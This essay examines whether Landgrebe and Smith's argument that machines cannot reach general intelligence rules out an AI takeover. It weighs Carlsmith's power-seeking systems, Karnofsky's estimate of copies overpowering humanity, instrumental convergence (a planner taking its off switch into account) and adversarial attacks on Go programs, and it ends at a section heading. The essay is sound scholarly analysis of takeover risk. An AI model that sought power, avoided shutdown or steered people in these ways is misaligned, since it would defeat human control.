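# Do impossibility arguments about machine intelligence remove the risk of an AI takeover?

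## The argument that machines can never take over

Researchers on AI risk use the term "AI takeover" for an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take that control back. A takeover is one source of existential risk, which is the risk, from any cause, of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both definitions describe an outcome, with no requirement of intelligence, consciousness or malice.

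Most disputes about AI takeover concern how likely it is and what would prevent it. A few philosophers instead make an impossibility argument, which holds that machines cannot in principle have human-level intelligence and so will never be in a position to rule. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make this argument at book length. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, by which they mean an AI that either equals or exceeds human intelligence, or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do.

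### Dreyfus and the first step

Landgrebe and Smith follow a tradition that the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought into the debate about computers half a century earlier. AI researchers made bold forecasts in the 1960s. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) answered that the research rested on a false picture of thinking, in which a mind applies rules to a store of separate facts.

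His main objection concerned relevance. A knife matters in different ways at a dinner table, in an operating theatre and in a fight, so a program that has to make sense of the knife must first identify the context. But it can do so only by applying a rule to further facts, and which of those facts matter depends on a wider context, which it needs another rule to identify. Learning does not obviously stop this regress, because a machine would have to recognise its first context without an earlier one to help it.

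Dreyfus thought humans never meet this problem because they are always already in a situation, with a body that anticipates what comes next and needs that make some things matter and others not. The same hazy layer looks like dust on an apple they take to be wax and like moisture on one they take to be fresh. A programmer cannot supply the missing needs as a list of goals, on this account, because human needs start out indeterminate. People often find out what they wanted only when something satisfies them, and cultures then reshape the needs. A digital machine has no such needs, because it only passes from one determinate state to the next. The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024) sums up the case in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* by saying that computers cannot acquire it because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice.

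That line is a little broader than what Dreyfus claimed. He wrote only about digital computers, and saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. He also forecast, wrongly, that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, have suggested that he showed only the limits of logical, rule-based systems that do not learn. Fjelland disagrees, and found in ChatGPT and GPT-4 the same weaknesses that Dreyfus had described fifty years before.

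Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2012 to criticize predictions of the singularity, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects around 2045. According to Fjelland, Kurzweil means the point at which computers match human intelligence, after which they go on to exceed it millions of times over. Dreyfus accused such forecasters of the "first-step fallacy", a label he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. A man who climbs a hill has no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* makes the same point with a monkey that gets a little nearer the moon with every branch it climbs but will never land there. Dreyfus added that people who long for the singularity want to escape death, and that they ask of technology what others ask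 of religion.

It is a fallacy to infer from last year's progress alone that AGI is coming. But pointing this out only removes one argument for AGI. It shows neither that AGI will never come nor what a system short of AGI could do to people. Dreyfus himself drew no comfort from his conclusion. He dismissed the advent of super-intelligent computers and warned instead of "subintelligent human beings", people who take the computer as their model and gradually come to resemble it.

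### A book against fear

Landgrebe reached similar conclusions from a different direction. He trained as a physician and biochemist, and found that mathematical models fitted his biological data badly. Later, as an entrepreneur, he turned down customers who wanted chatbots because he thought nobody could model such systems properly. He told Dormehl (2022) this story in *Why AI will never rule the world*, an interview published about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

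The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022 with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. When asked which fear he meant, Smith cited the literature on the singularity and named Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers and Elon Musk. He said that he and Landgrebe had also found some fear among ordinary people that AI would eventually take over and change the world in ways that harmed them.

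Musk, Chalmers and Bostrom have slightly different concerns. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022) cites Musk's 2020 prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator". Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, is known in the debate mainly for arguing that the brain is a machine and that engineers will therefore be able to emulate it before long. One could accept that argument without expecting AI to become a dictator. Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, argues that machines will surpass human intelligence and that humans may then lose control of them.

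In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument unchanged. They add a chapter on the limits of physics, meant to support the rest, and apply the argument to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They also discuss practical know-how, which they accuse AI researchers of ignoring, attack the idea that we might be living in a simulation, and propose renaming "AI ethics" the "ethics of human uses of AI". The fourteen chapters cover the human mind, the limits of mathematical models, and the limits and potential of AI. Danger and takeover come up in the book's main title and subtitle, but not in any chapter title.

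### The intelligence argument

Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies mainly on a distinction between complex systems and logic systems. A complex system, such as the weather or a brain, is one whose behaviour no mathematical model can fully capture and predict. They list seven properties, any one of which makes a system complex. A logic system has none of them, so a mathematical model can predict what it will do. Engineered machines, such as a nuclear reactor, are logic systems, though they add that a reactor becomes a complex system when it gets out of control.

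With these terms in hand, one can write out the case against takeover in full:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that allows it to operate inside a computer.
3. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate such a system in software.
4. So nobody can build AGI.
5. A takeover would require AGI.
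6. So machines will never take over.

Landgrebe and Smith usually give only the first two claims as their reasons. The premise about emulation, which means reproducing the workings of the brain in software closely enough to yield its abilities, is clearer in *Astral Codex Ten's Your Book Review*, where the reviewer condenses the argument and puts emulation first. The argument fails without this premise, because Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI allows for a machine that only copes as well as humans do, and the argument needs a reason why such a machine would have to copy a human.

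To support the claim that nobody can model the brain, Landgrebe told Dormehl that biologists have no model of how even the most primitive bacterial cell works, let alone a neuron or billions of connected neurons. Fjelland repeats the book's figure that even an archaeum, among the simplest of living things, involves the interaction of more than 100,000 biomolecules. Landgrebe and Smith do not think more research will close this gap. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and Smith says that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

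In their view, machine learning does not avoid this problem. Hastings (2024) explains in *In Our Own Image*, the introduction to a symposium on the book, that whatever runs on a digital computer is a mathematical function, whether a programmer wrote it or a training process derived it from data. If no mathematical function can adequately model human intelligence, then a function learned from data cannot either.

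Suppose all of this is right. The first four lines of the argument, which are about minds and what engineers can build, are then established. The last line is about danger, and it follows only with the help of the fifth, which says that a takeover would require AGI. This can be called the necessity premise. Let G stand for "there will be AGI" and T for "there will be a takeover". An impossibility proof, if it succeeds, establishes not-G. Getting from there to not-T also requires "if T, then G", which is a claim about how power works and does not follow from any theorem about complex systems.

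The premise is easy to miss because the wording usually only implies it. In the summary of their book, Landgrebe and Smith begin with an AI that could "equal or exceed human intelligence" and end by ruling out systems that are "more powerful than humans", which is a different thing. The word "singularity" can shift in meaning in the same way. Kurzweil's singularity, as Fjelland describes it, is about how intelligent computers are. In the University at Buffalo announcement, the singularity is the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, and Landgrebe and Smith are supposed to have ruled that out.

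Landgrebe and Smith did not invent the premise, since the scenarios they attack depend on superintelligence. The author Sam Harris, for instance, expects a superintelligent AI that might treat humans "like ants", and they reply that he has not asked what intelligence is or how anyone could engineer it in a machine. That is a fair argument against Harris, because his scenario fails if superintelligence is impossible. But refuting the scenario their opponents favour does not rule out every other route to a takeover.

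The strength of the impossibility claim is another reason to examine the premise. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can engineer a machine that rivals the cognitive performance of a crow. They also accept that machine learning can outperform humans in confined settings with fixed rules, and that a program such as AlphaGo plays Go better than any person. They define intelligence as the ability to respond appropriately to a new situation at once, without trial and error, so a machine may beat every human at a task without having any intelligence. This definition is reasonable, but the more a machine can do without counting as intelligent, the less reassuring it is to learn that no machine will ever be intelligent.

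### The will argument

Landgrebe and Smith have another line of defence, which would still stand if somebody did build a superhuman machine. Smith treats it as the core of their answer to Bostrom. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every AI system is mathematical in nature, and nobody can model a will mathematically.
2. So no machine can have a will, and therefore none can have an evil will.
3. Without a will a machine cannot seek power, and without an evil will there is nothing in the machine to be afraid of.
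4. So the only danger from machines is the danger from the people who build and use them.

Smith uses "will" to mean something like the capacity for intentions and goals, and he leaves open whether the human will is free. He is not always equally sure of the first step, that computers cannot have a will. He told Dormehl that this is so as far as the available evidence goes, which is weaker than a proof. In their reply to the symposium, he and Landgrebe say without qualification that chimpanzees have a will, that computers never can, and that anybody who worries about machines seeking power has overlooked that seeking power requires a will.

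The third step of the argument moves from minds to danger. It assumes that nothing can seek power without a will, and that nothing is to be feared on its own account unless it wishes people ill. The second assumption is false as it stands, because people are right to run from an out-of-control reactor, which has no wishes. Smith would presumably reply that people fear the reactor as they fear a gun. He allows for that kind of fear but holds that the evil belongs to the person who aims. The comparison works for machines that do what somebody aims them at. But when a machine does something its makers neither wanted nor foresaw, there may be nobody who aimed it, and asking who is evil does not help much in deciding whether to worry.

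So the will argument also depends on a necessity premise, though a different one from that of the intelligence argument. The premise is that control of humanity's future can pass to machines only if the machines *want* it. The definition of takeover contains no such condition, so anyone who adds it has to argue for it, and an argument about the mathematics of the will does not by itself justify it.

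### Accepting the proof and keeping the worry

Fjelland makes this point even though he accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI. He calls their book important and brilliant, and places it in the tradition of Dreyfus and the European philosophers Dreyfus drew on. But he asks, "is general intelligence required to rule the world?" He answers, partly as a joke, that given the politicians of the last decade, he does not think we can exclude the possibility that idiots may rule the world.

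Fjelland writes that computers may still rule the world, but he warns that he does not mean it literally, and he rejects the picture in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots rise against their makers and kill them. His remark therefore does not support the prediction of a takeover. He is concerned with what technology does to the people who come to rely on it. He asks whether ruling takes general intelligence but, by his own account, does not pursue the question. He does show that one can believe without contradiction that AGI is mathematically impossible and that machines remain a serious danger, because the danger he describes does not depend on AGI.

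Landgrebe and Smith answered him in the symposium. They granted that reliance on technology can erode human skills such as map reading, but explained that their book is about whether anyone can create intelligence, and that assessing the value of technology is a job for sociologists. That is a sensible limit for a book, but it is hard to reconcile with a subtitle that promises AI without fear. Fjelland thinks they need only change the title and remove the subtitle and the last page to fix this.

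## Whether a takeover requires human-level general intelligence

Fjelland asked whether ruling the world takes general intelligence and then moved on to other matters. Landgrebe and Smith pass over the question just as quickly. Early in the foreword to their book, they bring up Musk's immortal dictator and tell the reader, "Relax. Machines will not rule the world." Their step-by-step argument, a little later, concludes that AGI is impossible. That conclusion supports their advice only if a takeover requires AGI, and how plausible that premise is depends on what one means by intelligence.

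### Two ideas of intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as a sudden and fitting response to a new situation without training or trial and error. They take this definition from Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the 1920s who wrote about what separates humans from other animals. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they add that an organism has this capacity because of its physical makeup, and that the response serves the organism's own goals. Crows have this capacity within the bounds of instinct. Humans also have what Landgrebe and Smith call objectifying intelligence, which lets them think in propositions and plan things for which no instinct prepared them, such as submarines.

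Bostrom uses "intelligence" differently, to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which steps lead to a goal), however the agent acquired it. Suppose a machine needs a billion attempts to learn how to plan a military campaign, and then plans campaigns better than any general. It has become more intelligent in Bostrom's sense, but it has shown no intelligence in Scheler's sense because it learned by trial and error.

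Bostrom is not alone in this. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions by experts, picked out what they had in common and turned it into a formula meant to apply to any machine:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. But the formula makes precise the idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across many environments. An agent that makes mistakes at first and learns from them loses only the reward it missed at the start.

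A proof that machines cannot have intelligence in Scheler's sense therefore does not show whether they can have it in Bostrom's sense, or in Legg and Hutter's. To rule those out too, one would have to add the premise that nothing can plan and predict well in a wide range of situations unless it can also solve novel problems all at once, as a crow does. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim and does not follow from the definitions.

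Landgrebe and Smith themselves give an example of a machine beating a person without, in their view, being more intelligent. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo is the better player but deny that it is more intelligent, because it cannot find new solutions to problems it has not met before. If they are right, Lee lost to an opponent that had no intelligence in Scheler's sense. Knowing that AlphaGo lacked such intelligence would have done little to reassure someone afraid of losing to it.

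Landgrebe and Smith concede that a machine can beat humans at Go while being less intelligent. The same may not be true outside Go, but the concession means that Landgrebe and Smith cannot treat "less intelligent" as a synonym for "less capable", and a takeover would be a contest of capability. They have to argue that, somewhere between playing Go and taking global power, a machine can't match humans without matching their intelligence.

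The psychologist Robert West drew a similar distinction in the symposium on Landgrebe and Smith's book. In *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, West (2024) finds their arguments cogent, though probably short of mathematical proof, but points out that they concern only one version of general intelligence. In another version, a system is generally intelligent if its output on a wide range of tasks meets the standards by which people call each other intelligent. West thinks computers could reach this within a few years without having AGI in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

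Landgrebe and Smith might reply that their definition of AGI also covers a machine that merely copes as well as humans do. If AGI means this, it is much more plausible that a takeover requires it, since a machine that copes badly with the human world is a poor candidate to take it over. But it is less plausible that mathematics rules AGI out, because it is harder to show that no machine can get results comparable to a crow's by some other route than to show that no machine can have a crow's sudden insight. An argument that uses the demanding meaning to show that AGI is impossible and the modest meaning to show that a takeover requires it does not establish its conclusion.

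### Dangerous systems without the word "intelligence"

Some researchers on AI risk avoid the question of human-level general intelligence by describing the systems they fear in other terms. The best-known attempt is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. The report is about what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it does better than the best humans at certain tasks that bring a lot of power, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent fairly accurately what it would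 gain by having and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith's conditions do not require suddenness, freedom from training or any likeness to humans. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could build a machine to look after young children in a playground. An APS system could lack that ability and be useless at much else, as long as it was very good at *some* of the tasks that bring power.

Landgrebe and Smith could still object that the AI systems Carlsmith describes plan with models of the world, and that nobody can fully model complex systems such as markets and governments. But Carlsmith requires only reasonably accurate models, and human politicians take power without a full model of society. Unpredictability might hurt machine planners more than human ones, though that has little to do with whether the planner has a mind like ours.

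Andrew Critch and David Krueger require even less in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as everything humans have done to the Earth so far, including farming and industry, and if no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the change, even if all of them wanted to. A prepotent technology need not be generally intelligent. It need not even make plans, which Carlsmith requires.

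Prepotence is not quite the same as takeover. A self-spreading technology that made the air unbreathable would be prepotent, but it would be odd to say that it had gained control of humanity's future, because humanity would have no future. Still, the difference will not matter much to someone reading a book that promises freedom from fear.

Irreversibility matters to what counts as a takeover. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten review of the book thought that machines of less than human intelligence could already rule the world, and cited Facebook, Twitter and TikTok as evidence. These examples refute the premise that a takeover requires human-level general intelligence only if "rule" is used so loosely that television qualifies too. The platforms have a great deal of influence, but companies run them, governments can regulate them and users can leave.

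Definitions do not show that anything fits them. Landgrebe and Smith could accept both definitions and still insist that no machine short of AGI will ever be an APS system or a prepotent one. They would then have to argue from what research, strategy and persuasion require, and a theorem about modelling the brain would not be enough.

### Karnofsky's calculation

AI systems might overpower humanity through numbers, without being any cleverer than humans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, makes this argument with numerical estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has the computers to train a model can use them to run a great many copies of it.

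Karnofsky's inputs come from a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated, by comparison with the brain, how much computing advanced AI would need. They are roughly 10³⁰ operations to train a model and roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one human-level copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky noted that this is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would have no bodies, but he thought they could break into computer systems, earn money and recruit human allies.

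Karnofsky's estimate is partly out of date. No developer has reported a training run anywhere near 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. If we use that figure instead of Karnofsky's and keep the computing power needed to run each copy the same, the number of copies falls from 300 million to about 160,000. That is about the workforce of a very large company, far less than a tenth of the world's workers. Karnofsky's figure for running each copy has held up better. A model that uses a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to produce each word fragment, and produces fifty fragments a second, performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

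Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have improved results by having models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each copy finishes less work per hour of computing. But developers now also often set several copies to work on one problem. In a system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead model that handed out parts of a research question to helpers did 90 per cent better on the company's internal test than a single model working alone. The system used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic warned that most programming work divides less well than research. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result fits what one would expect, since extra copies help more where a job splits into parts than where each step depends on the one before.

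Karnofsky's calculation still assumes that each copy is human-level, so it doesn't refute the necessity premise. It works well against people who think a takeover requires superintelligence, even with only 160,000 copies. But Landgrebe and Smith deny that there will be even one human-level copy. Running more copies of a system multiplies the skills it has but doesn't add the ones it lacks, so a hundred million copies of AlphaGo could still only play Go.

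So the calculation counts against the necessity premise only if copies could match humans at enough of the relevant tasks without being intelligent in Scheler's sense. Speed and numbers would then make up for many shortcomings, but without that ability, no number of copies would be enough.

### What an open world demands

Landgrebe and Smith's best reply here, which they do not spell out, is that a takeover would happen in a world of armies, banks, courts and weather, without the fixed rules of a board game. People who saw what was going on would change their behaviour to prevent it. Nobody has done it before, so there are no past successes to learn from. Nor could a machine simply try it many times, because a failed attempt would put people on their guard. It would have to do the right thing in a new situation more or less at once, which is almost word for word what Scheler meant by intelligence.

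Biological evidence also seems to support the view that a takeover requires human-level general intelligence. Many animals are stronger, faster or more numerous than humans, but none has ever taken control of the planet. Humans did so with the help of what Landgrebe and Smith call objectifying intelligence, which lets them plan together for places and problems that nobody has encountered before.

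Evidence from Go favours Landgrebe and Smith. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays at superhuman strength. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though weak human players could beat it. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions in which KataGo made terrible blunders. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, then learned the method and beat KataGo in fourteen games out of fifteen without a computer's help. These results weaken the case that narrow skill could carry a machine to world power, because opponents could look for unusual situations that the machine handles badly.

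I would not take the defence further than that, however. <br>

The attack on KataGo worked because its opponents could use trial and error against a frozen copy as often as they liked, while KataGo could not learn from its defeats. In a struggle over real power, both sides would face unfamiliar situations, which humans often handle badly. The important question is whether the machine would handle them worse than its human opponents, and a test on unfamiliar tasks can measure that without settling what intelligence is.

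A takeover could also consist of many ordinary steps rather than one unprecedented act. Winning contracts, running systems that people stop checking and persuading one official after another all resemble things that have happened thousands of times. Landgrebe and Smith accept that software can steer people on a large scale. Among the real dangers of AI, they list private systems that shape what people see, prefer and do to suit whoever runs the system. Humans are in charge in their example, but it shows that software can influence people without having intelligence in Scheler's sense.

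A machine can also learn by trial and error in private, by practising in simulation, and what one copy learns can be passed on to the rest. West adds that developers are building agents that create their own inputs and work through a problem in repeated steps, which gives them a chance to correct themselves. He thinks the humans in control would determine AI's effects if it only ever answered one prompt at a time and people could always stop it.

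Landgrebe and Smith's broad use of the word "narrow" further weakens the defence. They count ChatGPT as narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts that bear on its training material, though they admit that its repertoire is very large. In this sense, a system could know law, chemistry, programming and rhetoric and still be narrow. The necessity premise requires that nothing narrow in this sense could run the world, which is much less obvious than the claim that a Go program never will.

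### Whether the risk argument uses one word in two senses

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) make a similar complaint about how risk researchers use the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that AI may reach superintelligence, at which point humans lose control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal, so a superintelligent machine might have a terrible or pointless goal.

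Müller and Cannon argue that the claim about losing control requires general intelligence, of the kind humans have, while the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A being with general intelligence can also ask whether its goals are worth having, so one cannot assume that it would pursue any goal, however foolish. The argument is invalid if its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if they use it in the same sense.

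The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction* (2021), and concluded that the standard argument for AI risk survives. A machine might understand every objection to its goal and still have no reason to change it, because it would judge the change by the goals it already has. People do something like this when they follow an argument for vegetarianism and keep eating meat. If Müller and Cannon insisted that a being that never acts on such reflection is not generally intelligent, they would be building good sense into the definition, which would only change what we call the machine that worries Bostrom.

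One can also argue, roughly as Carlsmith does, that instrumental intelligence is enough for humans to lose control, even without general intelligence. Müller and Cannon have to deny this, and in doing so they rely on something very close to the necessity premise. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore cite Müller and Cannon in support, since the two give a reason for the step that *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* skips.

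This reasoning seems to assume that a merely instrumental system stays within its task, looking for the best move without considering anything beyond the board. That describes AlphaGo well, but not every system that looks for means to an end. A planner whose model of the world includes an off switch can take the switch into account without ever reflecting on its goals. Risk researchers call the general tendency instrumental convergence. How far a system looks beyond its task depends on how much of the world it represents. Müller and Cannon allow that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they do not attribute this to superintelligence.

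### How little the two sides have argued with each other

Landgrebe and Smith have mostly not debated these points with the researchers they criticize. On the book's web page, they list dozens of interviews, reviews and articles up to February 2025, but few encounters with anyone who argues for existential risk. Judging by their titles, most of the interviews are with sympathetic or neutral hosts.

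In the symposium, the philosopher Jonathan Simon challenged the necessity premise by arguing that, even if there are limits to how well a computer can cope with its environment, some computers might still beat humans at a wide range of tasks that matter for gaining power. Landgrebe and Smith responded by switching to the will argument, and added that chimpanzees outperform humans in many tasks and that computers can too. They did not rebut Simon's point about capability, which suggests that the intelligence argument alone cannot support their conclusion.

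In May 2023 they appeared with Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, in a webinar on ChatGPT hosted by the National Association of Scholars. In *AI and ChatGPT. Should We Be Worried?*, the association summarized the book as arguing that AI poses no threat because it is entirely different from human general intelligence. Petersen had argued in the *New York Post* a few weeks earlier that AI does pose a threat. He had once set out to refute Bostrom, but found that Bostrom had already answered his objections. Petersen (2023), in *Time for a timeout on ‘horrors’ of A(lien) I(ntelligence)*, agrees that AI will be very different from humans, but this is part of what worries him, because a machine that does not share our biological history will not share the wants that came with it.

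So the difference between human and machine reassures one side and alarms the other, but doesn't by itself justify either reaction. Petersen's case also needs AI to improve itself until its science and technology far exceed ours. Landgrebe and Smith would object that research is about what nobody knows yet. Landgrebe admires AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but stresses that it does worse on proteins from families whose structures nobody has worked out. If machines can do science only near the edge of what humans have already done, Petersen's scenario is doubtful, but if they can go well beyond it without Scheler's intelligence, so is the premise that a takeover requires such intelligence.

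The longest reply to Landgrebe from someone who expects disaster is a September 2024 podcast episode, *Insights from the Doom Debates on AI*, in which Liron Shapira plays excerpts from an interview with Landgrebe and responds to them. Landgrebe describes AI as a way of finding patterns and automating repetitive processes. Shapira objects that this sounds like a limit but isn't one, because the description would also fit a system that found patterns well enough to solve astrophysics, or one that extrapolated its way to a plan for taking over the world.

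Shapira is right that the description sets no ceiling. But Landgrebe argues for a ceiling because complex systems lack the regular patterns that mathematics needs, and imagining a super-extrapolator does not answer that argument. Shapira is more convincing when he uses real cases, such as AlphaFold 3. He says that Landgrebe would have called protein folding hopelessly complicated five years before.

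Landgrebe and Shapira also disagree about how useful AI is in attack weapons, which can be checked. Landgrebe says that both sides in Ukraine depend on AI to make sense of their sensor data, but that it is much less useful in attack weapons. Attacking requires active perception, the constant interplay of moving and sensing seen in a hunting animal, and he thinks machines can only approximate it poorly. Shapira calls this a bold prediction, gives it a few per cent chance of being right, and points to drones that already chase their targets. If Shapira is right, this weakens the defence of the necessity premise, because hunting a person who is trying to escape is an open-world task against an opponent who adapts.

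Shapira's picture of how things might go wrong starts from computer viruses, some of which have survived since the early 2000s and still do damage although nobody wants them. He asks what would happen if such a virus became able to outsmart humans in more and more ways. Existing viruses show that software can persist without any intelligence, but they have not taken over anything, and Landgrebe says machines will not be able to outsmart people. Shapira concedes that replying to a recording is one-sided, and he invited Landgrebe to debate him on the show. The book's web page lists Shapira's episode but no such debate.

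## Whether a capable machine has to copy the human mind

Even if a takeover required a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do, Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that nobody can build one, and their proof concerns only one way of building it. They write in the foreword to their book that "the only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, and they leave their case against the alternatives to later chapters. Two contributors to the symposium on the book attack the premise that emulation is the only way: Jonathan Simon and William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who is Smith's colleague at Buffalo.

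Simon finds a second premise in Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work, that a machine could cope with storms, markets and people only if it had reliable mathematical models of them. If both premises are false, one can accept everything Landgrebe and Smith say about brains and weather and still expect very capable machines.

### Seven properties and a standard for models

Both premises depend on what Landgrebe and Smith mean by a complex system. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, goes through the seven properties that make a system complex in their sense. Simple examples help to explain them:

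1. Evolutionary character: the system gains and loses elements, and sometimes whole types of element, as a language does with words and turns of phrase.
2. Element-dependent interactions: what happens between elements depends on what kind of thing they are. In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from a molecule of ATP to a protein, and none of the three could take over another's role.
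3. Force overlay: several of the basic forces of physics act at once. Gravity pulls on the blood in a vein while electromagnetic forces act between its molecules.
4. Non-ergodicity: averages do not reveal what the individual system will do. An investor who goes bankrupt in a bad year never collects the average return of all investors.
5. Drivenness: energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, as the sun's heat does with the weather.
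6. Context dependence: the border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. Oxygen in the air becomes part of whoever breathes it in.
7. Chaos: tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. A double pendulum that starts a hair's breadth higher soon swings quite differently.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence has all seven properties of complex systems, and there is evidence that such systems are hard to model. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but, as the Astral Codex Ten reviewer points out, they still cannot model the worm's behaviour.

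According to Landgrebe and Smith, nobody can have an "adequate and synoptic" model of a complex system. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes their definitions. A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build the system or reproduce its behaviour. It is adequate for a set of requirements if what they build with it meets them. The model need not be exact, as long as its errors do not matter for the purpose.

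Whether a model is adequate depends on its purpose. The same weather forecast may be adequate for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow but useless for choosing a wedding date next summer. So the claim that nobody can model the brain adequately is incomplete without a stated purpose for the model.

Having one of the seven properties also does not show that approximation will fail. Three or more bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, and no general formula gives their paths. But Simon notes that NASA landed its OSIRIS-REx spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home, and that it changed another asteroid's course by crashing a second spacecraft into it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the solar system's gravitational behavior can be treated almost as a logic system. Since they also say that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex,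 their claim that nobody can model complex systems needs exceptions.

Simon considers only systems that have all seven properties, which he calls fully complex systems, and grants for the sake of argument that adequate and synoptic models of some of these are out of reach. He rejects the quickest argument for this, which is that a computer model is itself a process in a logic system and so can only model a logic system. He thinks this confuses a representation with what it represents. A flat map, for example, can show how high a mountain is.

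### Coping with storms and markets

Simon calls the argument about the surrounding world the coping argument, and traces it mainly to an article that Landgrebe and Smith published in 2021. Applied to machines, it goes like this:

1. People live among fully complex systems, such as the weather and the stock market, and cope with them.
2. A machine could cope with these systems only by modelling them adequately and synoptically.
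3. Nobody can build such models.
4. So no machine can cope as people do.

Simon objects that "cope" is ambiguous. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three in the afternoon a month from now. People have no special faculty that prepares them for this, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. People also accidentally offend their friends and elect con men. They get by on rules of thumb that often work, and a machine can follow rules of thumb too.

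If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate and synoptic models would, then people do not cope, and the argument's first premise is false. If it means muddling through, then the second premise has no support, because muddling through does not require such models. Simon adds that the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes are arguably computer models, though imperfect ones.

Landgrebe and Smith accepted in their reply that the argument has this flaw. But they said that it was Simon's argument, not one from their book, and that they looked forward to seeing him fix it. They also called its premise about unmodellable systems false, which must be a slip, because that premise is their own central claim.

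The coping argument is probably not Simon's alone. In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith write that humans evolved to cope successfully with surroundings full of changing complex systems. More recently, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they describe their central argument as being that nobody will ever achieve the models that cognitive behaviour in open-ended, complex environments requires. This is at least very close to the coping argument, since it attributes the difficulty to the environment. If they hold the coping argument, they need an answer to Simon's dilemma.

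Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people muddle through far better than any program could, and that machines lack the skill this takes. Simon doubts that complexity explains this skill. He points out that a hurricane is also complex and chaotic, and that doesn't help it survive for long. He finds it very hard to name an intellectual ability that computation could not support at least as well as any alternative anyone can describe. This challenge is not a proof, but I don't see a reply to it in Landgrebe and Smith's theory of complex systems. We have to test machines to find out how well they muddle through compared with people.

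### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

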